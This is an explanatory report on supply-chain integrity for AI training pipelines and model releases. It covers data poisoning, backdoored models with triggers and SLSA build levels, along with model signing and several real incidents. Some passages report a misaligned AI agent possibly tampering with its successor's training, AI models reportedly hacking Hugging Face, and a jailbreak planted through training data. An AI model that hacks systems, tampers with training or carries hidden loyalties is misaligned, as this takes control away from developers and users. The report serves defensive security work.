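# Supply-chain integrity levels for AI training pipelines and model releases

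## What can be altered between the training data and the released model?

A software supply chain is the series of steps that turns source code into a product running on a user's computer. Supply-chain integrity levels grade the strength of a maker's evidence that nobody tampered with the product during those steps. Software engineers have had such levels for some years, but AI developers mostly have not, although a trained model also passes through many people and machines before anyone uses it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that the theft of model weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds) already has a published framework with a threat model and defences. They know of no equivalent that defines security levels for tampering.

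Integrity here means only that the files are the ones the maker produced and that nobody has secretly changed them. Security engineers distinguish it from confidentiality, or secrecy, and from availability. A thief who copies a company's weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, because the company's own copy is unchanged. A model that anyone may download has no confidentiality but can still have full integrity. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding harms only availability.

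### From the crawl to the download

A large language model, for example, is a program that writes text or code by predicting which piece of text comes next. Its pipeline is a chain of artefacts, which are the files or bundles that each step consumes or produces. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, treats training as a kind of software build that turns input artefacts and some settings into output artefacts.

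The developer first gathers huge amounts of text using crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, and stores it with datasets from elsewhere. Other programs then remove duplicates and junk, attach labels, and sometimes add synthetic text from an older model. The artefacts at this point include the crawler and filter code, the raw data, the cleaned data, and a configuration file that sets the share of text from each type of source. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Another file, the tokenizer, cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads.

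Pretraining, the long and expensive stage, teaches the model to predict that text. It needs the developer's own training code, a framework such as PyTorch (a library that runs the arithmetic on specialised chips), and dependencies, which are other people's packages that the code relies on. Engineers usually bundle all this into a container image so that every machine in the cluster runs the same software. The run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume after a crash.

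Post-training starts from one of those checkpoints. The developer trains the model further on smaller, mostly private datasets, such as sample conversations and human ratings of the model's answers, and each round produces another checkpoint. The developer then evaluates the model with separate test questions and scoring code, and uses the results in deciding whether to release it.

Packaging a model for release creates new artefacts. The developer may first quantise the model, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on smaller machines. This produces a different weights file from the one that came out of training. The developer then bundles the weights with a tokenizer, a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, and a chat template, which is a short piece of code that formats a conversation into the single stream of text the model expects. The developer uploads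 the bundle to a model hub such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets. A user downloads it, and a loading program opens it.

The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle different stages. Much of the risk arises between stages, when the model sits in separate storage and passes from one team to the next.

### Digests, signatures, attestations and provenance

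A developer who releases a model as one file can run the file through a cryptographic hash function, commonly SHA-256, to get a digest that is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A user who downloads the model can compute the digest again and compare it with the developer's.

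Comparing a file's digest with a published one protects the user only if the published digest is authentic. An attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably replace the digest printed beside it. The developer therefore uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a digital signature over the digest. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker swaps the file, the old signature no longer matches, and the attacker cannot make a new one without the private key.

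A bare signature shows who vouches for a file, but not what they are vouching for. An attestation adds this as a signed statement about an artefact, such as "the file with digest 7c1e… passed a malware scan on 3 May". Provenance is a record of how an artefact was produced, such as "training job 212 on cluster B produced file 7c1e… from dataset 90ab… with code version 4f2d…". A signed provenance record is also an attestation. Since the dataset has a digest and perhaps provenance of its own, a reader can trace the file's history further back. For a release with many files, the developer lists them all with their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest.

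These checks compare files and keys but don't test how training on the data would affect a model. If somebody poisoned dataset 90ab… before the developer computed its digest, every check in the example would still pass.

### Where an attacker can act

Six kinds of alteration cover most of the walk, and they differ a lot in the access they require.

| Alteration | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
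|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Text that the model will learn from | None for public web data; mostly insider access for post-training data |
| Altered filter | The code, labels or mixture settings that decide what the model sees | Inside the pipeline, or control of a package the filter uses |
| Compromised dependency | A library, container or tool that the pipeline runs | The account or server of whoever publishes it |
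| Altered checkpoint | Saved weights between two training steps | Write access to the developer's storage |
| Weight swap | The whole set of weights, for one prepared elsewhere | Write access to storage, or the publishing account |
| Malicious file on a hub | A new upload with harmful code inside the model file | An ordinary user account |

Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first. An outsider can plant text on public pages and wait for a crawler to collect it, but can't control whether the text survives the filters or has the intended effect. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 poisoned documents were enough. An insider is better placed, because they can read the filtering code and write examples to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet their private post-training data less strictly than text from the open internet.

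Tampering with the filter is harder to notice than tampering with the data. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a compromised Python package could modify training data without anyone noticing. The mixture settings, which determine how much of each data source goes into training, are a few numbers in a file, and an attacker who edits them can change the model without altering any documents.

Banerjee and Aarne are fairly unconcerned about tampering with checkpoints, because setting weights to zero leaves obvious zeros and adding random noise makes the loss (the error score that developers log at each checkpoint) jump visibly. Their reasoning seems right for crude damage, but it is less reassuring if an attacker trains a stolen checkpoint a little further, so that it behaves normally except when given a trigger, and then puts it back. The loss curve might barely move. They do worry that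 an attacker could replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned model trained separately. Their remedy is to sign checkpoints and verify provenance at each stage.

### Sabotage, subversion and who would attempt them

The attacker's goal matters as much as the point of entry. Banerjee and Aarne call an attack sabotage if it makes the model worse, for instance less capable or more expensive to run, and subversion if it makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. Subversion takes more varied forms. Evaluators can detect a steady political slant if they ask the model enough political questions. A backdoored model behaves well until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase or signs that it is working on government code, and only then writes insecure code or drops its safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne call the most extreme form a secret loyalty,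 in which a model schemes for its attacker across many situations without a trigger. They consider this the gravest long-term threat but think that current models lack the abilities for it.

States rank as the most likely attackers. They have money, unpublished software flaws to exploit, and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems, but the diplomatic consequences of getting caught hold them back. Insiders rank as moderately likely attackers. They include junior engineers with direct access to data and weights, and executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups might try, mostly through crude poisoning of public data, but would probably fail more often.

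A misaligned AI agent, one whose goals have diverged from its developer's, could tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that current models could do this. The break-in part of such an attack has seemed more plausible since July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI admitted in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models when Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) appeared.

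Criminals come last, because ransomware and data theft pay better than corrupting a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a possible exception, in which a trader buys certain shares and then poisons a model that hedge funds consult so that it favours those shares. They think the effort and uncertainty would deter most people.

### Three incidents

The PyTorch attack of December 2022 targeted a dependency. PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds relied on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own server. Somebody registered a package of the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got that package instead. According to PyTorch, it contained a program that collected user names, environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines)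 and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, then sent them out disguised as internet address lookups. The program ran only when some code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, and the stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on 30 December but did not say how in its notice. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI under the new name.

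The second incident involved model files. In late February 2024 (Vumetric, *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines*, 2024), the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. JFrog found them with a scanner that checks new uploads several times a day. The usual method, explained in JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, exploits pickle, a Python file format that can carry instructions as well as data. The instructions run when a user loads the model. One upload connected to an outside server and handed over control of the user's machine.

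It is hard to judge from JFrog's account how bad this was. JFrog says the count covers only real, harmful payloads, but also that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters. The server behind that one upload had an address on a South Korean research network. When JFrog connected a decoy machine to an attacker's server, no commands arrived, and the connection dropped after a day. Still, users had reported a related upload as dangerous, and Hugging Face at the time labelled suspicious pickle files as unsafe but did not block their download.

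The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026 is the best documented of the three. LiteLLM is a library that lets an application call models from many providers. Its build process ran Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying a fixed version. In LiteLLM's own account, *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) believe that a compromised Trivy package read the long-lived publishing passwords stored in the same environment. The attackers then bypassed the build process and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. Reviewing the public source code would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code was never added there.

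A bug in the malware exposed it. The malware in version 1.82.8 launched every time Python started, and each launch started Python again, until a machine at the company FutureSearch crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of its engineers traced the fault and the company reported the package to PyPI. Without the bug, the malware might have run for far longer. The length of the exposure is unclear. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but according to a timeline by the security firm Integrity360, FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed an unpinned version before 16:00 to check their systems.

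LiteLLM used the checks described earlier in its clean-up. It downloaded its published releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, computed the SHA-256 digest of each, and compared the contents with the matching version of the source code. It has since begun to sign its container images. Integrity360 attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which looks like ordinary theft. So the low rank that Banerjee and Aarne give to criminals may be right for attacks on the model but too low for attacks on the software around it.

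The PyTorch and LiteLLM attacks targeted ordinary software that AI developers use. The Hugging Face uploads delivered the attack in a model file, but the payload was ordinary code and did not depend on what the weights had learned. None of the three is known to have changed a model's learned behaviour. They still matter for training because the credentials that such malware collects could give an attacker access to the storage where a developer keeps its data and checkpoints.

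No developer appears to have publicly confirmed tampering with a production training run. The nearest confirmed case is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2024 it acknowledged dismissing an intern who, in its words, "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project (quoted in Futurism). ByteDance said that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, the South China Morning Post reported. The company also denied the figure of $10 million in damage that appears in Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

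Banerjee and Aarne also report a case of subversion from outside the developer. In 2025, they say, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. They treat this as proof that integrity attacks already happen in practice. However, their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an admission by DeepSeek or an independent test would be. The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence that no tampering has occurred, because a developer that found tampering would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered can go unnoticed.

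## How do integrity levels work for ordinary software?

Python's installer accepted the malicious LiteLLM and torchtriton packages without checking who had built them or from what source code. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification meant to make such checks routine. The Open Source Security Foundation hosts it, and the current version is 1.2. The higher a product's level, the harder it should be to fake the evidence of how it was built.

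The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, illustrates the problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that intruders hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. They had broken into the build platform, the machines and services that turn source code into a finished program, and installed an implant that added the malicious code during each build. Reviewing the source code would not have helped, because the attackers added their code later. A signature on the finished update wouldn't have helped either, because SolarWinds would have been signing the infected file.

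The specification sorts its levels into tracks. The Source track covers whether the source code is what its owners intended, and the Build track covers whether the finished file came from that source. An early draft, version 0.1, combined the two in a single scale from 1 to 4, so a company with an excellent build platform but no code review could not reach level 4. With separate tracks, a company can get credit for progress in one area while still behind in another. SLSA notes that the maintainers can also add a track without invalidating the levels people have already reached.

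### The Build levels

A build platform runs jobs for many users, whom the specification calls tenants. A tenant chooses the source code and writes the build steps, which run in a build environment such as a virtual machine. A separate part of the platform, the control plane, sets up the environment and starts the job. Only the platform's administrators should be able to change the control plane.

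Build Level 0 has no requirements and suits test builds that never leave the developer's machine.

At Build Level 1, the platform automatically produces a provenance record for each build. The record identifies the finished file by its digest and lists who built it, the build process and the main input. This catches honest mistakes, such as a release built from code that isn't in the official repository. It doesn't stop a determined attacker, because nobody has to sign the record and anyone can write a false one. At SolarWinds, the record would have listed the correct source code beside the digest of an infected file.

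Build Level 2 requires a hosted platform instead of an engineer's own computer, and the platform's control plane must generate and sign the provenance. A customer who checks the signature will then notice if somebody swaps the file or edits the record after the build. This would have helped in the Codecov attack, where somebody used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users downloaded the product from. It would have done little for SolarWinds, because the implant tampered with the product before the platform signed anything. SLSA says that an attack on Level 2 "may be easy to perform". Much of the benefit is deterrence, since an employee would have to break a rule deliberately and risk being fired.

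Build Level 3 requires a hardened platform. Each job gets a fresh environment, no job can affect another (even one from the same project), and no build step can reach the signing key. Without these rules, an attacker could run a job that replaces a standard build tool on a shared machine, then wait for the next job to use it. An attacker could also use the cache, where a platform keeps half-finished pieces to save time. They could compile a login check with a setting that makes it always succeed, then leave the result in the cache for a legitimate build to use. To prevent this, the platform labels each cached piece with digests of everything that went into it, including the settings.

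Build Level 3 would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, but how much harder depends on what access the attackers had. If they had controlled only a build job, the platform would have deleted their implant along with the build environment, and they would have had to break in again for every release. If they had an administrator's access, Level 3 might not have stopped them. The specification lists SolarWinds among the attacks its framework could have prevented, but it states that Level 3 doesn't cover compromise of the platform itself, such as by a malicious insider. I think it is right in its more careful claim that the higher levels make it harder to forge provenance and keep a foothold.

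### A practical test for Build Level 3

In the talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, Mishaev, an engineering director at the software company GitLab, gives a quick test for Level 3. A platform fails if an attacker who fully controls one build job can still obtain a trusted attestation.

The test must also require that the attestation be false. A hijacked job can always produce a malicious file, and a Level 3 platform will sign a true record of the job, source code and settings that produced it. The attacker can't get a signed record that falsely lists somebody else's source code. If they build from their own altered copy of a project, the record lists that copy, and a customer who expects the official repository rejects the file.

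The specification lets a job report the digest of its own output, so a malicious job could claim to have produced a legitimate file that it never touched. The attacker gains nothing from this, because the record still points to the wrong source.

An accurate provenance record offers less protection when the attacker compromises the legitimate build job. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their packages directly, which users could have caught by checking provenance. If they had instead used the compromised Trivy scanner to alter the package during the build, the official source and platform would have matched, and the signature would have been genuine.

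GitLab meets the test because its own servers write the provenance after a job ends and sign it with a token the job can't access. According to Mishaev, teams stuck at Level 2 often sign inside the job, or share machines between jobs with only containers to separate them. He puts the added build time at 30 to 90 seconds for a naive setup and about 15 seconds for a tuned one, though he doesn't give the method behind these figures in his slides.

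Provenance helps only if someone checks it. A package index or installer has to confirm that an approved platform signed the record, that the digest matches the file, and that the source repository and settings are the ones expected for that package. Checking this at installation is the specification's defense against the kind of attack used on PyTorch, because the fake torchtriton package would have had no provenance from the expected platform.

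### The Source levels

The Source track begins one step earlier, when somebody changes the code. Version 1.2 has four levels above zero.

| Source level | Requirement | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, which stores every version under a fixed identifier | Confusion about which version somebody used |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and record who changed what in signed provenance | Releasing malicious code and then erasing it from the history |
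| 3 | Make the system enforce the owner's own rules on protected code | An engineer skipping required tests |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | One insider adding malicious code alone |

At Level 3, the owner must show that each rule has applied continuously. If an administrator switches a rule off to push a change through and then switches it back on, the owner can claim continuity only from the next version.

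Moving to Level 4 helps most against insiders. In the SushiSwap theft, a contractor with access to the code changed it to redirect cryptocurrency to themselves, and SLSA suggests that a second reviewer could have caught the change. Review can still fail if two employees collude, if the reviewer approves the code without reading it, or if an attacker writes malicious code that looks harmless even to a careful reviewer. The specification states that it doesn't address these cases. Reaching the highest level on this track would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers didn't need to change the source code.

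### Hermetic and reproducible builds

People often confuse two further properties that could make a build easier to trust. A hermetic build uses only inputs declared and fixed in advance, and has no other access to the network or the host machine. A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit identical output whenever it is repeated from the same inputs.

This Python program contains one build with each property. The list `files` holds the declared inputs, `compress` stands in for a compiler, and `download` stands for any function that fetches a file from the internet.

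```python
from concurrent.futures import ThreadPoolExecutor, as_completed
from zlib import compress

def build_a(files):      # hermetic, but not reproducible
    with ThreadPoolExecutor() as pool:
        jobs = [pool.submit(compress, f) for f in files]
        return b"".join(j.result() for j in as_completed(jobs))

def build_b(files):      # repeatable for now, but not hermetic
    parts = [compress(f) for f in files]
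    return b"".join(parts) + download("helper.bin")
```

`build_a` reads only the files it receives. But it processes them in parallel and joins the pieces in the order they finish, so two untampered runs can produce files with different digests. Training runs have a similar problem on a much larger scale.

`build_b` joins the pieces in a fixed order and gives the same output every time, as long as the website keeps serving the same `helper.bin`. Whoever controls the website can change the program without touching any declared input. If they change the file before anyone builds, two independent rebuilders will both download the bad version and produce identical outputs.

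The properties therefore help with different attacks. A hermetic build gives a complete list of what went into the product, so an investigator knows where to look. A reproducible build lets a second platform check the first one's output. This might be the most direct defence against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, because a clean platform building the same source code would have produced a file without the implant, with a different digest.

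The specification calls this arrangement "verified reproducible" and lists it as one optional way to meet the Build requirements. A single attack can compromise all the rebuilders if they run the same flawed software. A company with secret source code would have to show it to outsiders or set up several separate platforms of its own, which SLSA describes as likely to be prohibitively expensive.

### What happened to the fourth Build level

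The 0.1 draft put both properties at its top level, SLSA 4. SLSA's *Future directions* lists four of that level's requirements:

- pinned dependencies, so that every build uses exactly the same versions
- hermetic builds
- provenance that lists every dependency
- reproducible builds

SUSE, a Linux company that documented its work on the draft's fourth level, also describes two-person review of source code.

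Version 1.0, the first stable release, had no fourth Build level. The maintainers postponed hermetic builds, the source requirements and a set of "common requirements" for running platforms securely. They explained in SLSA that these parts were likely to change in ways that would break early adopters' work, and that they preferred to publish something small and stable in a reasonable time. A hermetic requirement is also hard to meet in practice because it means substantial changes to both the platform and every individual build, whereas most of the work for Level 3 is on the platform.

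Version 1.2 has since restored two-person review as Source Level 4, but the rest is undecided. According to its page on future directions, a Build Level 4 could include a more hardened platform and complete knowledge of a build's inputs, and the four old requirements "may or may not" return.

The working draft of the next SLSA version is inconsistent about Build Level 4. Its separate *Future directions* page no longer mentions the level, but the single-page edition still does. This may just be untidy editing. The draft's Build track ends at Level 3, and nothing in the draft suggests that a fourth level is close.

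For a case like SolarWinds, the missing common requirements may matter more than the missing fourth level. They included approval and logging of all access to the platform, which would hinder someone with an administrator's account. Both versions of the future directions page mention a possible Platform Operations track that would bring them back. The draft also contains a Build Environment track, under which a build machine's software must match known good values when the machine starts. At the track's third level, the hardware helps prove the match. That could expose an implant in the machine's basic software, but not one installed after the check.

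### Design rules and exclusions

According to the specification, each level should bring a concrete security benefit, such as stopping a particular class of attack, and not just mark incremental progress. Build Levels 2 and 3 fit this rule because Level 2 addresses tampering after the build and Level 3 addresses tampering during it. The maintainers try to keep the levels few enough to remember but numerous enough that each one is not too hard to reach. They treat a new track as a last resort, mainly for threats unrelated to those in the existing tracks.

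Another rule is to trust platforms and verify artefacts. Examining a build platform takes skilled people a long time, but a computer can check a signature instantly. It is therefore more efficient to examine a few platforms thoroughly and let software check the thousands of files they produce. However, one compromised platform can endanger everything built on it, as happened at SolarWinds. The specification recommends trusting as few platforms as possible and concentrating the hardening work on them.

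The maintainers also prefer attestations to inferences. A company that lets only its official platform publish releases can't safely infer that every release is sound, because permissions change over time and somebody usually ends up with access they shouldn't have. Signed provenance for each file gives the company a check that doesn't depend on the permissions being right.

Code quality is one of three areas that SLSA lists as outside its levels, so a program full of security holes can reach the top of the Build track. Another is the honesty of producers, which SLSA can do little about. For example, SpySheriff claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious, and perfect provenance would only have confirmed that it came from its producer.

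Finally, a product's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, so a program at Build Level 3 may contain a library at Level 0. The maintainers chose this because otherwise nobody could claim a level until everything earlier in the chain had one, back to the compilers used to build other compilers. Customers can check each dependency separately, but no single grade covers a product and all its dependencies. The working draft partly fills this gap with a Dependency track, which grades how carefully an organisation takes in other people's packages.

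### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google used many of these ideas internally before SLSA existed. Borg, the system that runs Google's services across its data centres, applies a check called Binary Authorization for Borg when somebody tries to deploy software. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, this check helps ensure that people have reviewed and approved production software before it runs, particularly if the software can reach sensitive data. The check covers every service on Borg, and Google later used its key concepts in SLSA.

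The main target is insider risk, which Google (2019) defines to include both employees who misuse their own access and outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Neither can put unreviewed code into production alone. Mukherjee (2021), in *The Chromium Chronicle #23*, describes a similar aim for Google's Chrome browser, namely that no single person should be able to compromise a build without somebody noticing.

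Google credits the check with reducing insider risk and making its production systems more uniform, but this is its own assessment, and outsiders have little way to test it. Google also had an easier task than most software makers, because it writes the code, runs the build platform and controls the machines where the check takes place. It can refuse to run software without a proper record, while a maker that ships its product to outside users has to persuade them to do the checking.

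## What does a signature on a released model prove?

A developer that signs its model weights has to rely on users to check the signature. Users who check it learn that somebody with access to a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not whether the files are safe or whether the developer described the training truthfully.

### Signing and checking a release

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free program for signing models of any size or format. The Open Source Security Foundation published the signature format that June as the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification. Suppose a developer wants to release a folder of five files. The program first hashes each file and lists the digests in a manifest, which might look like this:

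```
weights-1.safetensors    3b9e…
weights-2.safetensors    c410…
tokenizer.json           77fa…
config.json              05d2…
chat_template.jinja      e8b1…
```

The program then puts the manifest into a standard layout, so that the same list always gives the same bytes, and signs it. It stores the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to modify or repackage the model (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). If the developer uses Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, the program also records the signature in a transparency log, a shared record in which anyone can detect a later deletion or alteration.

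A user who downloads the folder checks it with the same program. The program confirms that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer, then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each digest with the manifest. The user should load the model only after the check succeeds, and should reject any file the manifest doesn't list, since an attacker may find it easier to add a file than to change one.

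The developer could instead sign each file separately, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises against it. Users would have to fetch and check several signatures, and the files could end up at different versions. An attacker could also pair new weights with an old tokenizer, each with a genuine signature. A single signed manifest prevents this. It still lists every file, so a user who needs only one of several formats in a folder can check just that one.

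CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, so a user can rule out tampering after signing, but not before it. The catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature confirms that NVIDIA published this copy, but the user has to trust NVIDIA to have got the right files from Meta.

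### Company keys and short-lived certificates

NVIDIA signs models with a company key, and users check the signature with a matching public certificate. The check works offline, which matters on isolated networks. But if the key leaks, an attacker can sign models as NVIDIA until somebody notices. Users also need an authentic certificate, which NVIDIA tells them to download from its NGC service. An attacker who took over NGC might replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so it is safer to obtain the certificate once and keep it.

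Sigstore avoids the need to keep a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a procedure in which the training job or engineer proves its identity with a login token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing program signs the model, records the signature and certificate in a log, and stores proof of the log entry beside the model. The log entry lets users verify the signature years after the certificate expires.

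This makes a stolen key almost useless, but attackers can target the login instead. Malware inside a release job, like the compromised Trivy scanner at LiteLLM, could request a certificate in the job's name and sign a malicious model. The log would record the extra signature, but someone would have to check the log to notice it. In its early instructions for the signing program, Sigstore therefore tells developers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

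CoSAI also favours short-lived certificates and cites SolarWinds as a case where leaked keys let attackers sign malicious files. That example seems wrong, because SolarWinds signed the infected updates itself and would also have signed them with a short-lived certificate.

To check a Sigstore signature, the user must know which identity to expect. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature, including someone who uploads a fake Llama model. The user must therefore specify both the expected signer and the login provider in the verification command.

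### Integrity, provenance and property claims

CoSAI sorts the statements that a developer might sign into three kinds.

| Claim | Example | What a downloader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "Model X has digest 7c1e…" | The files match the ones the signer vouched for | How the signer made them, and whether they are safe |
| Provenance | "Process P made model X from inputs I" | The process and inputs, according to the signer | Whether the record is true and the inputs were clean |
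| General property | "Model X scored 82% on test T" | A result that the signer stands behind | How the model behaves outside the test |

Every claim carries the words "as attested by identity A", and the user decides whether to trust A. If A turns out to have lied, users can stop trusting A's other claims. This works best for lies that somebody can discover. Anyone with the weights can rerun a public test and catch a false score, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that a developer left a dataset out of its provenance record.

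Provenance claims matter because, as Google (2023) argued, inspecting a model isn't enough to tell whether somebody injected bad behaviour. Property claims are useful because outsiders can make them too. An auditor who tests a model can sign the result together with the model's digest. If the developer later swaps the weights, everyone can see that the auditor's result applies to a different file.

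When these documents appeared, the signing software mostly handled integrity claims. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues listed support for extra information in the signature as still to come, and in September CoSAI described signed provenance as a goal for future releases.

Signing protects users from a malicious model hub altering a model only if they check the signature against the right identity. CoSAI therefore also overstates what signing achieves when it says that signing "completely eliminated" this risk.

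### The time needed to hash a large model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes per second, hashing it in one stream takes about 17 minutes. SHA-256 has to read a file in order, but the hashing program can divide a large file into pieces and put a digest for each piece in the manifest. With 64 streams, each running at that speed, the job takes about 16 seconds.

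The 16-second figure requires storage that can deliver 128 GB per second, and measured speeds are much lower. Sigstore timed its program on a 14 GB model, once on each of two machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) timed a 140 GB download on a rented cloud server. The last column of this table scales these results up in proportion.

| Setup | Speed | Time for 2 TB |
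|---|---|---|
| Assumed, one stream | 2 GB/s | 17 minutes |
| Assumed, 64 streams | 128 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, whole files | 1.2 GB/s | 28 minutes |
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces | 7.8 GB/s | 4 minutes |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 0.11 GB/s | 5 hours |
| Kliukovkin, second pass over a cloud disk | 0.12 GB/s | 5 hours |

The four-minute estimate may be too high for a fast machine. A 14 GB model splits into only about 14 pieces, so most of the 48 processors were probably idle. A 2 TB model would use all of them if the disks could supply data fast enough.

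Kliukovkin also found that a user can avoid nearly all of the delay by hashing the file while it downloads. For the 140 GB file, this changed the total time by less than 0.1%, because the processor hashes data faster than it arrives. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read the whole file from disk again. These figures exclude the time to check the signature itself, which doesn't depend on the model's size.

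### Checking on the GPU

After a model is checked at download, someone with access to the disk could still change it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore delays the check until the weights reach the memory of the GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models). Some data centres send models straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor where ordinary signing tools compute digests.

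Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes thousands of them at once. It then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest is left, forming a Merkle tree. The fastest version reads the weights where they already are in memory, and needed only 54 MB of extra space for an 8.6 GB model.

Gan and Ghodsi report that this version ran 11 to 269 times faster than a CPU. The top figure comes from SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs handle slowly. With the more common SHA-256, the best result was about 52 times faster. The real advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because their comparison hashed the model in a single stream on the CPU, and splitting the files alone made Sigstore's test run more than six times faster. The largest model they tried had 1.6 billion parameters, and the software runs only on NVIDIA chips.

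Sentry can also check training data, which is harder because training programs shuffle the examples. It uses a lattice hash, which adds up the examples' digests so that their order doesn't matter. Sentry keeps a running total for each data provider and compares it with the total the provider signed. In one test on a text dataset, checking took 5% of the data-processing time, compared with 76% when the main processor did the checking. The total is complete only after Sentry has processed every example, so the model has already trained on a tampered example by the time the check fails.

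Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory when it signs a model. If the training job runs on the same GPU, this seems to conflict with SLSA Build Level 3's rule that no build step can access the key.

### Dangerous formats and unsigned files

The people who uploaded malicious pickle files to Hugging Face could have signed them with their own accounts, and the signatures would have been valid. Code in a pickle file runs when the file is loaded, so a user has to check the signer before loading it. Sentry would probably check too late, since it hashes weights that are already in memory. CoSAI suggests that organisations can refuse pickle files, whoever signed them. Safetensors, the format in the manifest above, avoids the problem because it stores only the weights and a description of them.

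Some developers sign a model's weights but not its smaller files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates around a model, which people often add or edit after signing. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole bundle and the user checks all of it just before running the model. According to the paper, this is rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as code they can freely change. Leaving the tokenizer out of the manifest creates a similar gap, because an attacker who edits it changes what the model reads.

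An attacker who controls the storage can also serve an unaltered older release that has a known flaw and a valid signature. Kliukovkin recommends that users specify the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

### Quantised, fine-tuned and merged copies

People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised copies, often in the GGUF format. Quantising rounds the weights, which changes the digest, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this signature proves only who published the copy. The publisher is usually a third party, who could sign a backdoored copy just as easily as a clean one.

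A user could check a quantised copy by quantising the signed original and comparing the digests of the two copies. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded enough information for a user to do this reliably. The original weights and other data were available for 148 of them, but no repository fully described the software environment used to make the copy.

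The environment matters because some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, rounding once instead of twice. That tiny difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and then the numbers in the file. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories and succeeded with only one using the published descriptions alone. Once they added the right compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, they recreated seven on an ordinary x86 processor.

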